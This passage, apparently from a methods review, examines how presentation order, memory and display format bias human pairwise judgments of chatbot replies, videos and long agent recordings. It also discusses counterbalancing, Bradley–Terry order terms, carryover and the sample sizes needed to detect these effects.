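*Same Words, Different Judgments*, by Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, reports the best-controlled test. It used 100 exchanges between people and chatbots, each with two alternative replies that were also converted to synthetic speech. Forty-six people listened to the replies and 48 others read them, judging up to 20 pairs each. Listeners had to play each clip to the end the first time. The replies came one after the other, in a counterbalanced order. People rated each reply from 1 to 100 on a slider that hid the number, then chose the better one or declared a tie.

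The researchers estimated the effect of order with a regression that accounted for reply length, the point in the session, and differences between people and between replies. The coefficient for "presented first" was −2.61 (95% confidence interval −4.65 to −0.58, *p* = 0.012).

The first reply scored 2.6 points lower than the second if the researchers coded order as 1 for the first and 0 for the second, and twice that if they used 1 and −1. The confidence interval fits the 1-and-0 coding, because with 920 audio comparisons and ratings this scattered, coding order as 1 and −1 would have given an interval about half as wide.

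The 2.6-point estimate is for audio. The estimate for text is 3.1 points, but the difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.73). The study was too small to rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

Order would rarely overturn a clear preference. When people named a winner, their ratings of the two replies differed on average by 27.9 points in audio and 41.7 in text. The order effect is about 9% of that gap in audio and 7% in text. It is also slightly smaller than the average gap between replies that people called a tie, which was 3.9 points in audio and 3.3 in text.

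A shift of 2.6 points would give the second of two equally good replies about 54% of the votes, if differences between ratings follow a bell curve. This estimate uses a subset of 30 prompts, in which individual audio ratings typically differed by about 19 points from the rating predicted from the rater and the reply. The difference between two such ratings therefore has a spread of about √2 × 19 = 27 points. The text ratings give almost the same vote share.

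Length had a slightly larger effect than order. Replies one standard deviation longer scored 3.5 points higher in audio and 4.9 in text.

The audio effect fell only from 2.6 to 2.3 points when the researchers accounted for how clear and natural each clip sounded. They repeated the audio test with three other voices, using 30 of the prompts and 15 to 17 listeners per voice, and the second reply was ahead by 1.2 to 3.3 points. In two further groups, people listened to the earlier conversation instead of reading it. The second reply was ahead by 2.5 points when one voice read the whole conversation, but the first was ahead by 1.6 when the user and the chatbot had different voices. These groups had at most 23 people each, so the differences between them may be due to chance.

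### A similar lean in training data

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar lean in a much larger dataset, built to train reward models. Several annotators judged each pair of written replies and were not allowed to call the two equally good. The researchers averaged the three most similar judgments for each pair. The second reply won 41.6% of the pairs and the first won 36.5%, while the rest averaged out to no preference.

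The second reply won 41.6/78.1, or about 53%, of the decided pairs. Its advantage in log-odds was ln(41.6/36.5) = 0.13, or about 23 Elo points. This is nearly as large as the 27-point gap between the top two agents in *Computer Agent Arena*.

Order may not explain all of this. Wang and colleagues point out that stronger models may have written more of the second replies. The annotators also gave each reply a separate helpfulness score, and the second reply scored higher in 39.3% of pairs and the first in 33.9%. This does not settle the question, because the annotators saw both replies when scoring, so order could have affected the scores too.

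People judged the second reply "slightly better" in 18.5% of pairs and the first in 14.8%, so the second won 56% of these close decisions. It won only 52% of the stronger preferences. If the second replies had come from stronger models, we would expect them to win at least as large a share of the stronger preferences as of the close ones. An order effect fits the pattern better, because order should matter most when two replies are about equally good. This isn't proof, since the models may have differed only slightly.

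*PerSo* (2026) tests social intelligence by having people and AI models choose between two persuaders. Its human answers have a similar problem. The correct answer came second in most of the cases people saw, so a preference for the second option could simply mean that they chose correctly.

To separate order from quality in both datasets, researchers would need people's choices on the same pairs in both orders. They test both orders more often with AI judges, which can show much larger effects. In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), swapping the order of two videos changed how often an AI judge preferred the human edit by 35 percentage points.

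### Judging the same pair in both orders

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested order effects in people in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*. They gave 75 crowdworkers 15 pairs each of short AI answers to one question. Each pair appeared twice, once in each order, so each worker made 30 comparisons. The workers clicked to reveal answer A, then answer B, and had to choose one.

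A worker showed order bias on a pair if they chose the same position before and after the answers were swapped. This happened in 20% of pairs, counting only the position, first or second, with the higher rate. Koo and colleagues do not specify which position.

Much of the 20% could come from workers who found two answers equally good and guessed, rather than from the order of the answers. Someone who guessed at random would choose the first position both times for about 25% of pairs and the second position both times for another 25%.

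The figure limits the size of the overall preference for one position. Suppose workers chose the second position both times for 20% of pairs and never chose the first position both times. For the other 80%, they would have preferred the same answer in both orders, so each position would win half of those comparisons. The second position would then win 20% + 40% = 60% of all comparisons. If workers had also chosen the first position both times for 20% of pairs, each position would win 50%. The favoured position's true share of wins should therefore be between 50% and 60%, which is consistent with the 53% and 54% from the other two studies.

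The workers may also have recognised repeated pairs and given the same answer as before, which would make them look more consistent than evaluators who see each pair for the first time.

### Left and right on one screen

When two outputs are shown side by side, the left one may have an advantage. The best evidence comes from web search. Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022), in *The Crowd is Made of People*, analysed judgments that Microsoft had collected to evaluate its search engine, Bing.

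In one test, 1,000 novice judges saw two pages of search results that were identical except for their backgrounds, one white and the other a neon green that made the text hard to read. When the green page was on the left, 32% of judges preferred it, compared with 21% when it was on the right. Moving it from right to left therefore raised its log-odds of being preferred by 0.57. Half of that increase is the advantage of being on the left instead of in a neutral position, so the left of two equally good pages would win about 57% of the votes if every judge had to pick one.

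The effect was much smaller among experienced judges, for whom being on the left raised a page's share of preferences by about 2%. They gave more than 50,000 preferences on about 5,000 pairs, and each pair appeared five times in each arrangement. Thomas and colleagues attribute the difference to the judges' experience, but the two groups also judged different pages, so it is unclear how much of it is due to experience.

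| Study | What people compared | Favoured position | Its estimated share of votes between equal options |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Same Words, Different Judgments* | Spoken or written replies, one after the other | Second | About 54% |
| Wang and colleagues | Written replies | Second | About 53%, if the replies were equally good on average |
| Koo and colleagues | Short written answers, revealed in turn | Not reported | 50% to 60% |
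| Thomas and colleagues, novices | Search results, side by side | Left | About 57% |
| Thomas and colleagues, experienced judges | Search results, side by side | Left | About 51% |

If people usually start on the left, these results suggest an advantage for whatever they see first, while the studies of successive replies suggest an advantage for the second. The findings may still be compatible. People can look back and forth between two pages of search results, so the left page may benefit from its position on the screen rather than from being seen first.

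### Order across a whole session

Evaluators usually judge many items in a row, and earlier items can affect later ones, apart from any effect of the order of two outputs within a pair. Thomas and colleagues studied this in more than 300,000 ratings of single web pages by almost 600 judges. If a judge's first rating in a session was "bad", later ratings were 9% more likely to be "bad" and 14% less likely to be "perfect". If the first rating was "perfect", later ones were 47% more likely to be "perfect". This effect faded over about ten pages.

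Sometimes the influence goes the other way. Thomas and colleagues describe an experiment by Scholer and others in which people started with 20 documents of either high or low quality. Those who started with poor documents scored later ones about 0.3 points higher on a four-point scale than those who started with good ones.

At Bing, scores on a 100-point scale rose by about one point for each hour of a session. Average scores were also 6.5 points higher in the highest-scoring hour of the day than in the lowest-scoring hour. Broukhim and colleagues found no such drift within sessions that averaged 27 minutes for text and 47 minutes for audio.

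A bias that affects a whole session distorts pairwise comparisons less than single ratings. If an evaluator is in a generous mood, both outputs in a pair benefit. But if evaluators rate recordings one at a time, with one agent's in the afternoon and another's late at night, the resulting difference could be larger than the 2.6 points that Broukhim and colleagues found for order within a pair.

In the sensation-weighting model, though, earlier pairs could still affect a pairwise vote by changing the evaluator's reference level.

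### What a small average can hide

The same bias changes more votes when two outputs are close in quality. Suppose coming second adds 0.13 to an output's log-odds of winning, as in the data from Wang and colleagues. An output that would win 50% of comparisons without the bias wins 53% if it always comes second, while one that would win 90% wins 91%. A benchmark with many weak models could therefore show little order effect overall, even though the ranking of its top few models depends on it.

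Opposite effects in good and poor pairs, like those Koh found with music, can also partly cancel out in an average. If order added 8 points to the second of two good replies and took 3 points from the second of two poor ones, the average effect across equal numbers of good and poor pairs would be 2.5 points. That is almost exactly what Broukhim and colleagues found in audio, but the bias within good pairs would be about three times as large.

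Their published results don't show whether this happened. Ratings averaged above 70 out of 100, so people found most replies fairly good. If their reference level was lower than that, the model would predict an advantage for the second reply. But if the replies themselves set the reference level, about half of them would be below it. The researchers already have the ratings needed to check the two kinds of pair separately.

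Individual differences can cancel out too. If half of the evaluators lean towards the first output and half towards the second, the average effect is zero, but each person's votes are still less reliable. This matters most when only one person judges each pair.

### No one seems to have tested long outputs

All of these comparisons were short. In Broukhim and colleagues' study, people took an average of 79 seconds to read and judge a pair of replies, and 136 seconds to listen to and judge a pair. Watching two 20-minute recordings would take about 18 times as long as the average audio trial.

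The effect was no larger in audio than in text, even though the audio trials took 1.7 times as long. This is weak evidence that order effects do not grow quickly over the first minute or two, but we can infer little from it about 40-minute recordings. Listeners replayed the first clip after hearing the second in 23% of trials, which would be much less practical with long recordings.

Public arenas collect votes on longer outputs, but their ratings do not measure the effect of order. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), people play two games in random order, both built by AI agents for the same task, and vote for the better one. The arena's version of the Bradley–Terry formula has a score for each agent but no term for order. *RSI Arena* (2026) shows two answers side by side. Its formula adjusts for style, because people prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers, but not for which answer is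 on the left. Both arenas could estimate these effects from their votes if they recorded the order or side.

*AgentLens* (2026) swapped the order of agent trajectories in AI judges' reviews of coding agents and found that order mattered less than the real differences between the agents. We can't infer from this how people would respond, because an AI judge, unlike a person, doesn't have to remember one recording while watching another for 20 minutes.

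No published experiment appears to have measured how people's choices change when the order of two long agent trajectories, or two videos lasting many minutes, is swapped. The 53% and 54% figures are therefore only a starting point for estimating the effect for long outputs, which could be larger, smaller or in the opposite direction.

The time required may be one reason. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 54% share for the second output, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 1,200 votes, not counting ties. If each vote requires watching two 20-minute recordings, that means about 800 hours of watching. Detecting a 60% share would take about 200 votes and 130 hours.

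## What does counterbalancing remove, and what does it leave?

Counterbalancing can stop an order effect from favouring one agent, even if researchers don't know how large the effect is. It works well when order gives the same advantage in every comparison, but less well when the advantage depends on which outputs the evaluator is comparing. It doesn't remove biases that are the same in both orders.

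### Three ways to balance the order

The simplest method is to randomise the order for each comparison. Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Any Forcing* to test a new way of generating video. They showed 48 evaluators 15 pairs of videos each, synchronised and side by side, and chose at random which video went on the left. Evaluators had to pick a winner from each pair. The 720 votes covered eight comparisons between the new method and a rival, with about 90 votes for each comparison.

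With so few votes, chance can put one method on the left more often than the other. In 90 coin tosses, a method might land on the left 54 times and on the right 36. Suppose two methods are equally good and the left video wins 57% of the time, as the left option did with the novice judges of search results. The method on the left more often would then win 0.6 × 57% + 0.4 × 43% = 51.4% of the votes. This hardly matters for Xu and colleagues, whose method won at least 62% of the votes in every comparison, but it could decide a close comparison.

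Exact balance removes this element of luck. In *From Scores to Samples* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 42 people rated five-second videos that two methods had made from the same 20 prompts. Each method appeared exactly 10 times on each side. On a scale of 1 to 5, the two methods averaged 3.35 and 3.05. If being on the left had added 0.1 to a video's score, both methods would have gained equally and the gap would still have been 0.30.

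Left and right placements can balance overall without balancing for each prompt. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether all 42 people saw the outputs for a given prompt in the same arrangement. If they did, a constant advantage for the left side would cancel out in the overall averages but not in the result for any single prompt. Researchers can prevent this by showing each pair in one order to half of its evaluators and in the reverse order to the other half.

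The third method is to give the same evaluator each pair in both orders, as Koo and colleagues did with short answers. This shows which evaluators tend to favour the first or second position. With two 20-minute recordings, however, each pair would take 80 minutes instead of 40, and evaluators would already have an opinion the second time.

### Measuring the order effect

In 1977 Davidson and Beaver added an order term, δ, to the Bradley–Terry model:

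ln [ P(first preferred) / P(second preferred) ] = *q*<sub>first</sub> − *q*<sub>second</sub> + δ

δ is positive when coming first helps and negative when coming second helps. Suppose agent A is better than agent B by 0.5, so that A would win 62.2% of comparisons if order had no effect. The table shows what happens when half of the evaluators see each order.

| δ | A's win rate when first | A's win rate when second | Average | Quality gap implied by the average |
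|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2% | 62.2% | 62.2% | 0.50 |
| −0.2 | 57.4% | 66.8% | 62.1% | 0.50 |
| −1 | 37.8% | 81.8% | 59.8% | 0.40 |
| −2 | 18.2% | 92.4% | 55.3% | 0.21 |

In the second row, the log-odds that A wins are 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 when A comes first and 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 when A comes second, which give the win rates of 57.4% and 66.8%.

Agent A comes out ahead in every row, so balancing the order keeps the ranking right. But a strong order effect makes the agents look closer than they are. When δ is −2, most evaluators choose whatever they saw second, and the difference in quality changes few votes.

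The 54 to 46 split for short replies corresponds to a δ of about −0.16, which would barely reduce the gap. If δ is much larger in magnitude for long recordings, a balanced study could find the right winner and still badly underestimate its lead.

Researchers can recover the true gap by averaging the log-odds instead of the percentages. In the last row, A's log-odds are −1.5 when it comes first and 2.5 when it comes second. Their average, 0.5, is the true gap, and half their difference, −2, is the order effect. Fitting the model with an order term does the same for many pairs at once. Readers can check this when a study reports win rates separately for each order.

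The same shrinkage appears in real data on seven baseball teams, where playing at home is equivalent to having a favoured position. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), the manual for the BradleyTerry2 statistics package, fits the model to their results with and without a home advantage. The estimated advantage is 0.30, which multiplies the home team's odds of winning by 1.35. Including it leaves the ranking unchanged but increases each team's estimated lead over the weakest team by 2% to 3%.

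### Order effects that differ between pairs

The order effect reversed between pleasant and unpleasant excerpts for Koh's listeners, so a single δ, which represents the same order effect in every comparison, does not fit their judgments.

A model from chess shows how to relax this assumption. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, lets the advantage of playing white depend on how strong the two players are on average. In the notation used here:

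δ = δ<sub>0</sub> + δ<sub>1</sub> × (*q*<sub>A</sub> + *q*<sub>B</sub>) / 2

δ<sub>0</sub> is the order effect when the average is zero, and δ<sub>1</sub> is how much the effect changes as the average rises. The model also has a separate outcome for ties, whose probability can depend on the players' average strength too.

Glickman fitted the model to 24,888 games from the US Chess Open tournaments of 2006 to 2019. Between two average players, white won an estimated 54.5% of the games that did not end in a draw. Between two equally matched strong players, the estimate was 55.4%. The increase is small, and it is uncertain because the 95% interval for the change with strength starts at zero.

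The evidence on ties is clearer. If neither colour had an advantage, the model's estimates would give draws in about 24% of games between average players and 28% between strong ones. (Glickman gives 49% for the strong players, but this does not follow from the published formula.)

White's advantage is part of chess, whereas an order effect is an error by the evaluator. But the same formula could describe Koh's reversal, with a negative δ for good pairs and a positive δ for poor ones.

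To test for a reversal, researchers would also need to know which pairs are good. Pairwise votes only reveal differences between options. Cattelan (2012) points out in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* that two people can make identical choices even if one likes all the options and the other dislikes them all. Researchers would need a separate measure of quality, such as a rating of each recording or a check of whether the agent completed the task. They could then estimate δ separately for good and poor pairs. They could do the same for short and long recordings to see whether the effect grows with length.

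A reversal could also bias a study that looks balanced. Suppose two equally good agents, A and B, each attempt 20 tasks. Both do well on the 10 easy tasks, where δ is −0.3, and badly on the 10 hard ones, where δ is +0.3. If A comes second on every easy task and first on every hard one, each agent comes first 10 times, but A always has the favoured position and wins 57.4% of the votes. Balancing the order within each task would prevent this.

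Counterbalancing does not restore the sensitivity lost through the Type B effect either. With the earlier weights of 0.6 and 0.8, a quality gap of 0.5 has an average effect of only 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 across the two orders. Researchers can test for the Type B effect by measuring each output's quality separately and checking whether votes follow the second output's quality more closely than the first's, as Hellström did with jingles.

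### When seeing A changes B more than seeing B changes A

The first output can affect how people judge the second, which researchers call carryover. Counterbalancing works if this effect is the same in both directions. The tutorial *Carryover Effects (2 of 4)* gives an example with two conditions. People average 8 points in one condition if they do it first and 10 if they do it second. In the other, they average 5 and 7. Going second adds 2 points in both conditions, so the difference between them is 3 points in either position.

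Now suppose people averaged 10 instead of 7 when they did the weaker condition second. The weaker condition's overall average would rise from 6 to 7.5, and the difference between the conditions would fall from 3 points to 1.5. Balancing the order would not correct this, because doing the stronger condition first now helps people more than doing the weaker one first. The psychologists Poulton and Freeman warned about this problem in 1966 and called it asymmetrical transfer.

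Counterbalancing can still leave the wrong agent ahead if the order effect is larger in one order than in the other. Suppose A is better than B by 0.2. A works slowly through the hardest receipts, so an evaluator who watches A first learns how difficult they are and rates B 0.6 higher for handling them. B moves through the same receipts so quickly that an evaluator who watches B first learns nothing about their difficulty, and A's rating doesn't rise. Averaged over the two orders, B comes out ahead by 0.1.

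When A comes first, its log-odds of winning are 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, so it wins 40.1% of the votes. When it comes second, its log-odds are 0.2 and it wins 55.0%. A's average is 47.6%, so B wins the balanced comparison even though A is better.

An order term would not reveal the mistake. The same win rates would occur if B were better by 0.1 and δ were −0.3. The researchers have only two win rates and have used both to estimate the quality gap and the order effect, so they cannot also estimate a difference in carryover.

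Medical researchers face a similar problem in AB/BA crossover trials, in which half the patients take drug A and then drug B, and the other half take B first. If A stays in the body longer, it may distort the results for B more than B distorts the results for A. Researchers often leave a "washout" period between the drugs so that the first can wear off. This would not work for evaluators, because a break long enough to remove the first recording's influence would also make them forget much of what they need to compare it with the second.

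A better test is to ask some evaluators to rate the first recording before they see the second. These ratings cannot contain carryover within the pair. If they favour A while the votes favour B, asymmetrical carryover is a possible explanation. But the ratings of A and B come from different people, some stricter than others, so it takes many more evaluators to detect the same difference. Failing to find carryover in a small sample would therefore not show that it is absent. Giving an early rating may also change how people vote, so researchers should ask only some evaluators for one.

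Comparing three or more agents can also reveal whether order affects one of them differently. If A does unusually well against every other agent when its output comes second, a single δ will not fit the results. But this would not show whether A's results when first or when second are closer to its true quality.

Poulton later issued a general warning against experiments in which the same people experience every condition. Greenwald (1976) replied that researchers should moderate such cautions without abandoning them. Pairwise votes require this design, because a person has to see both outputs to say which is better, but researchers can use separate ratings to check the votes.

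### When evaluators see the same pair twice

Evaluators who see a pair in both orders may remember their first verdict and repeat it. In a blog post about personality tests, Anglim (2008) suggests that people may try to be consistent with their earlier answers. Anglim therefore leaves at least a few days between tests and checks whether the order affected the results.

Showing people the same pair in reverse order is meant to cancel order bias, but the bias can remain if they repeat a verdict they remember. Suppose A and B are equally good, and whichever output is shown second gets 54% of the votes. Everyone first sees A and then B, so B wins 54%. Later, they see B and then A. If they judged the pair afresh, B would win 46%, for an average of 50%. If they all repeated their first verdict, B would win 54% again, and the average would be 54%.

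If half of the evaluators instead remember their first verdict and repeat it, B wins 0.5 × 54% + 0.5 × 46% = 50% on the second viewing and 52% across both viewings. If everyone remembers, B wins 54% both times, and the second viewing doesn't correct any of the order bias.

The order effect also looks smaller than it is. When half of the evaluators repeat their earlier verdicts, the output shown second wins 54% of votes on the first viewing but only 50% on the next. A researcher who pooled the two viewings would estimate that it wins 52%.

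Researchers can start half of the evaluators with A and the other half with B, so that both agents gain equally from remembered verdicts. To measure the order effect, they should analyse the first viewings separately. If the effect is clearly weaker on the next viewing, evaluators may be repeating their earlier verdicts, but the effect may also weaken because they know both recordings better by then.

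A gap of several days should reduce repetition, but people may remember a verdict on a 20-minute recording longer than one on a short answer. Showing each person a pair only once is usually better when researchers have enough evaluators.

### When both orders give the same wrong answer

In the earlier example with four five-minute segments, extra weight on the late segments made B win, and this would happen in either order.

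If votes depend on the difference between the two scores, equal weights give A a lead of 0.5 and 62.2% of the votes. With more weight on late segments, A trails by 0.2 and gets 45.0% of the votes, whichever recording comes first. The estimated δ would be zero, so a researcher who looked only for order effects would miss this reversal.

To detect this kind of weighting, researchers have to change the recordings themselves. They could put the same error early in one version and late in another, as the television engineers did with picture faults, and balance the order of the two versions. If evaluators prefer the version with the early error regardless of which version comes first, the error's position in the recording affects their verdict.

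### Identical pairs and ties

Researchers can measure the order effect more directly by occasionally showing evaluators the same output twice as if it were two different ones. Any preference for the first or second then can't be due to quality. Identical pairs would have helped to show whether the second reply was preferred more often in Wang and colleagues' training data because of its position or because it came from stronger models.

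The pairs should include both good and poor outputs, and researchers should analyse the two kinds separately. Identical pairs cannot detect asymmetrical carryover, because both outputs have the same influence on each other. They also may not work well with long recordings, because an evaluator will probably notice when an agent makes exactly the same mouse movements a second time. Changing the colours or file names might hide the repetition, if those changes do not affect how good the run seems.

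Allowing ties helps separate order effects from habits of guessing. *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (2024) describes a model in which people report a tie when the difference they experience, including any effect of order, is smaller than a threshold. Suppose two outputs are identical, δ is −0.16 and the threshold is 0.4 on the log-odds scale. The first output then wins 36% of the votes, the second wins 44%, and 20% are ties. The second still leads, even though evaluators who cannot tell the outputs apart can report a tie instead of guessing.

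Some studies ask whether one output is slightly or much better than the other. Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, extends the Bradley–Terry model to such graded answers but assumes that order has no effect. Researchers who use a graded scale would therefore need to add an order term to these models too.

### How many votes are enough?

In a balanced study, researchers can test for an overall order effect by counting how often the second output wins. Detecting a 54% share would take about 1,200 votes, as estimated earlier. For a 53% share, with the same 80% chance of detection and 5% significance level, the number rises to about 2,200, not counting ties:

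*n* ≈ (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.5)² / 0.03² ≈ 2,200

Here 1.96 comes from the significance level, 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection, and 0.03 is the distance from an even split. If a fifth of the votes are ties, the total needed rises to about 2,700. Each vote requires watching two 20-minute recordings, so even 2,200 votes would take nearly 1,500 hours.

Researchers could still detect larger effects in existing studies without collecting new data. Xu and colleagues report their results by rival method and setting but not by side. Their 720 votes would have been enough to detect a split of about 55 to 45 between left and right.

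Testing whether the effect differs between good and poor pairs can take many more votes. If the second output wins 53% of good pairs and 50% of poor ones, researchers need about 8,700 votes, divided equally between the two kinds. If it wins 53% of good pairs and 47% of poor ones, the difference is twice as large and about 2,200 votes are enough. In that case, researchers would find no overall order effect however many votes they collected, because the two opposite effects cancel out.

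These calculations treat every vote as independent, which is unrealistic when each evaluator judges many pairs. Agresti explains that ignoring the dependence between votes can still give good estimates in large samples, but makes the calculated margins of error wrong. Suppose each evaluator judges 20 pairs, and whether they pick the second output on one pair has a correlation of 0.05 with whether they pick it on another. The required number of votes is multiplied by 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, which raises it from 2,200 to about 4,300. With five pairs per evaluator, the multiplier is only 1.2 and the study needs about 2,600 votes, but it needs more than 500 evaluators instead of about 215.

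## Which ways of showing and scoring long outputs ease the load on memory?

Counterbalancing spreads the effects of forgetting across both agents, but evaluators still forget. Researchers can also change how evaluators watch and score the outputs, so that the verdict depends less on memory.

| Format | What the evaluator has to remember | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One after the other, verdict at the end | All of the first output and most of the second | The oldest material is the hardest to recall |
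| Synchronised, side by side | What just happened on the other side | Divided attention |
| Short excerpts | A few seconds or minutes | Slow or scattered faults disappear |
| Scores during viewing | What has happened since the last score | Scoring distracts or interrupts |
| Free replay or re-reading | Where to look again | Time, and evaluators see different material |
| Preview of everything before judging | As much as before, but with a better idea of the range | Extra viewing, and an early first impression |

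### Ten-second clips and shorter ones

Television engineers usually keep their test clips short. The ITU's *Methodology for the subjective assessment of the quality of television pictures* (2012), a standard from the UN's telecommunications agency also known as BT.500, describes tests in which viewers see clip A for 10 seconds, a grey screen for 3 and clip B for 10, then see both clips again and score them. Experience with one such method suggested that longer clips did not help viewers grade the picture. Memory biases can distort longer tests but were not significant with 10-second excerpts.

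Digital compression makes picture quality change over time, so the ITU came to regard the 10-second clips in these tests as too short for a representative judgment. It also found it very hard to pick clips that represented the whole service. Similarly, an evaluator who sees only 10 seconds of an agent opening receipts has too little to judge the agent's work as a whole.

Even 10 seconds may be more than viewers need when the picture stays much the same. In *On the Optimal Presentation Duration for Subjective Video Quality Assessment* (Mercer Moss, Wang and colleagues, 2016), 24 students at the University of Bristol compared four videos with versions damaged by compression or blur, in clips lasting 1.5, 3, 5, 7 or 10 seconds. The researchers treated a larger gap between the scores for the original and the damaged version as a sign of accuracy. The gap was smaller with 1.5-second clips than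 with clips of 5, 7 or 10 seconds, but the effect was small, and the gap did not differ reliably among those three longer lengths.

Mercer Moss and colleagues recommend 5-second clips, mainly for steady content like theirs. This would cut a 25-second trial to 15 seconds. In one of their videos, the camera stopped moving after about 7 seconds, and the gap in scores was much larger in the 10-second version. They suspect that damage was easier to see in the still picture, which included printed text, so the last 3 seconds apparently helped by showing something new.

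Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) also used very short clips in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, an early paper on training AI from human comparisons. People compared one- or two-second clips of simulated robots or Atari games. They needed a while just to understand the situation in very short clips, but for longer clips the time per comparison grew roughly in line with clip length. The researchers chose the shortest clips for which this was true. A two-second clip can show whether a simulated robot is doing a backflip, but it is too short to show whether an agent has counted every receipt once.

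Short clips may also make people stricter. Mercer Moss and colleagues describe an earlier study in which viewers gave higher scores to videos of one to four minutes than to clips of 10 to 30 seconds. Its researchers thought that people watching longer videos paid more attention to the content and became less critical of the picture.

### Scoring while watching

The ITU also describes a method for measuring changing quality, in which viewers move a slider throughout a programme while a computer records its position twice a second. Each programme segment lasts at least 5 minutes, and a session lasts 30 to 60 minutes. Viewers rate the picture in front of them, so they have little to remember. But they react at different speeds, which may distort an average over a segment.

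Researchers still have to turn the slider ratings into one score. ITU discusses weights that shrink exponentially towards the start of the video, like those of Hamberg and de Ridder. These weights help predict the rating a viewer would give from memory, including any recency effect. A plain average gives each minute equal weight, so it is better for removing that effect.

In a side-by-side version, viewers watch an original and a processed copy together and rate the copy's faithfulness with the slider. Some pairs contain the original twice, to check that viewers score them close to 100. Side-by-side viewing works well here because both screens show the same scene at the same moment, which is rarely true of recordings of two agents.

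A slider also suits picture faults better than agents' mistakes. Viewers can see a blurred face when it appears, but an evaluator may learn only at minute 15 that the agent copied a total from the wrong month at minute 6. For agents, it makes more sense for evaluators to pause at intervals, score the stretch since the last pause and write a note they can add to later.

Some biases remain even when people score each item right after seeing it. Contest judges who did this still favoured later acts, and a rating of one turn in a conversation can reflect the evaluator's opinion of the whole chat so far.

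### Letting evaluators go back

In one ITU method, a viewer working alone can switch between A and B until they have formed an opinion of each. They typically do this two or three times, for up to 10 seconds at a time. Another television method, SAMVIQ, lets viewers replay every version as often as they like. According to Mercer Moss and colleagues, one comparison found SAMVIQ more accurate than a method in which the same number of viewers rate single videos, but SAMVIQ takes longer.

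Researchers can also repeat the material themselves. The ITU describes a test in which viewers see the whole set of clips three times in different orders. The first round only helps them settle their opinions, and the score is the average of the other two. The results depend less on the order of the clips, but each clip takes up 45 seconds of the session instead of 23. Playing two 20-minute recordings three times would take two hours.

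Text makes going back much easier. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (De Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) introduced PreferRead, a record of how 300 people read 1,000 pairs of chatbot replies, with three people reading each pair. The text stayed blurred except where a person pointed the mouse, so the software could log what they read. A prompt and its two replies averaged 356 words.

People returned to the prompt or to one of the replies in 54% of trials. They re-read the reply they chose in 38% of cases and the one they rejected in 25%. Among those who re-read anything, 74% went back to their chosen reply last, perhaps as a final check. Letting evaluators re-read freely may therefore refresh their memory of the reply they already prefer more than their memory of the other.

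Re-reading was more common among people who agreed with each other about a pair. Careful people may both re-read more and agree more, so this does not show that re-reading improves judgment. Switching back and forth between the two replies was more common among people who disagreed, perhaps because the choice was hard. To find out whether re-reading helps, researchers would have to let some evaluators re-read and prevent others from doing so.

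De Langis and colleagues found no bias towards the first or second reply. They had nearly 3,000 judgments, so they would probably have detected a split of 53 to 47. Easy re-reading might explain why they found no bias when other studies of written replies did, but the studies also differed in other ways.

People did not read everything, even though they could re-read. They skipped more words near the ends of replies, especially in the reply they rejected, so they could miss a fault in the last lines even though it was on the screen. This is the opposite of a recency effect within an output.

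### Seeing everything before judging

An evaluator who has seen only one recording doesn't know how good the other will be, so a preview could help them use the scale consistently from the start. Lilly (2009), in *Optimizing stimuli order in marketing experiments*, tested this with 136 students, who rated how similar six music dictionaries were. Each card described a pair of dictionaries by their number of entries, number of sheet-music pages and condition, so Lilly could compare the ratings with measured differences.

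One group previewed all 15 cards, then rated them in any order. Three other groups followed set orders, including one that spread each dictionary's appearances evenly across the session. The distances implied by the preview group's ratings correlated at 0.915 with the measured distances, compared with 0.890 for the group with the balanced order. Lilly gives no significance test for that difference. The preview group changed 39% of its ratings on review, significantly less than the 54% to 60% in the other groups. Several students in the other groups felt they should judge more harshly as they went on, but nobody in the preview group did.

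Lilly ranked the preview group best on all six measures, although the difference in time was not significant. But this group also chose its own order, so the preview may not explain the whole result. The students were judging similarity, not quality, and could take in a card in seconds. Evaluators of 20-minute recordings could preview a few short excerpts from each, but the excerpts might give them a first impression that the full recordings don't support.

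### What evaluators of long outputs watch today

Some studies let evaluators skip much of a long video. In *Echo-Infinity*, Bian, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested a video-generation method by asking 30 researchers in the field to choose the best of five videos for each of 50 prompts. The evaluators had to watch 30-second videos in full. For each 240-second video, they had to watch the first 10 seconds, the last 10 and at least 40 seconds of their choice from the rest.

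Watching five such videos in full takes 20 minutes, while watching only the required minimum takes 5. Over the study's 1,500 votes on these videos, the rule could reduce viewing from 500 hours to 125. But an evaluator could vote after skipping up to three minutes of each video.

Suppose two videos each contain one very brief fault somewhere in the middle, and an evaluator picks 40 of the 220 seconds at random to watch. The chance of seeing any given fault is 40/220, or about 18%. The evaluator would see both faults 3% of the time and neither 67% of the time. In the remaining 30%, they would see only one fault and would probably prefer the video whose fault they missed.

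A fault in the first or last 10 seconds of a video, by contrast, would always be shown. Under this rule, each moment at the beginning and end is about 5.5 times as likely to be seen as a moment in the middle. Even evaluators with perfect memories could therefore seem to show primacy and recency effects.

Real evaluators choose where to look, and some faults stay visible, so an evaluator who misses a change in a character's clothes at minute 2 may notice it at minute 3. Bian and colleagues wanted evaluators to see both early and late quality, because errors can build up as a video gets longer. Their method won 72% of the votes on the long videos, and missed faults are unlikely to explain that lead. Partial viewing is riskier with agents, because an agent may overwrite a file in four seconds and leave no sign of it on the screen.

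Checking a whole video closely takes a long time. In *NarrLV* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of storytelling in generated video, annotators watched every video in full and compared 600 pairs on how well each video showed the scene, the events in the prompt and the changes from one event to the next. They had a written breakdown of the prompt to check against. This took about 3 to 6 minutes per video, although most videos lasted only 5 to 12 seconds.

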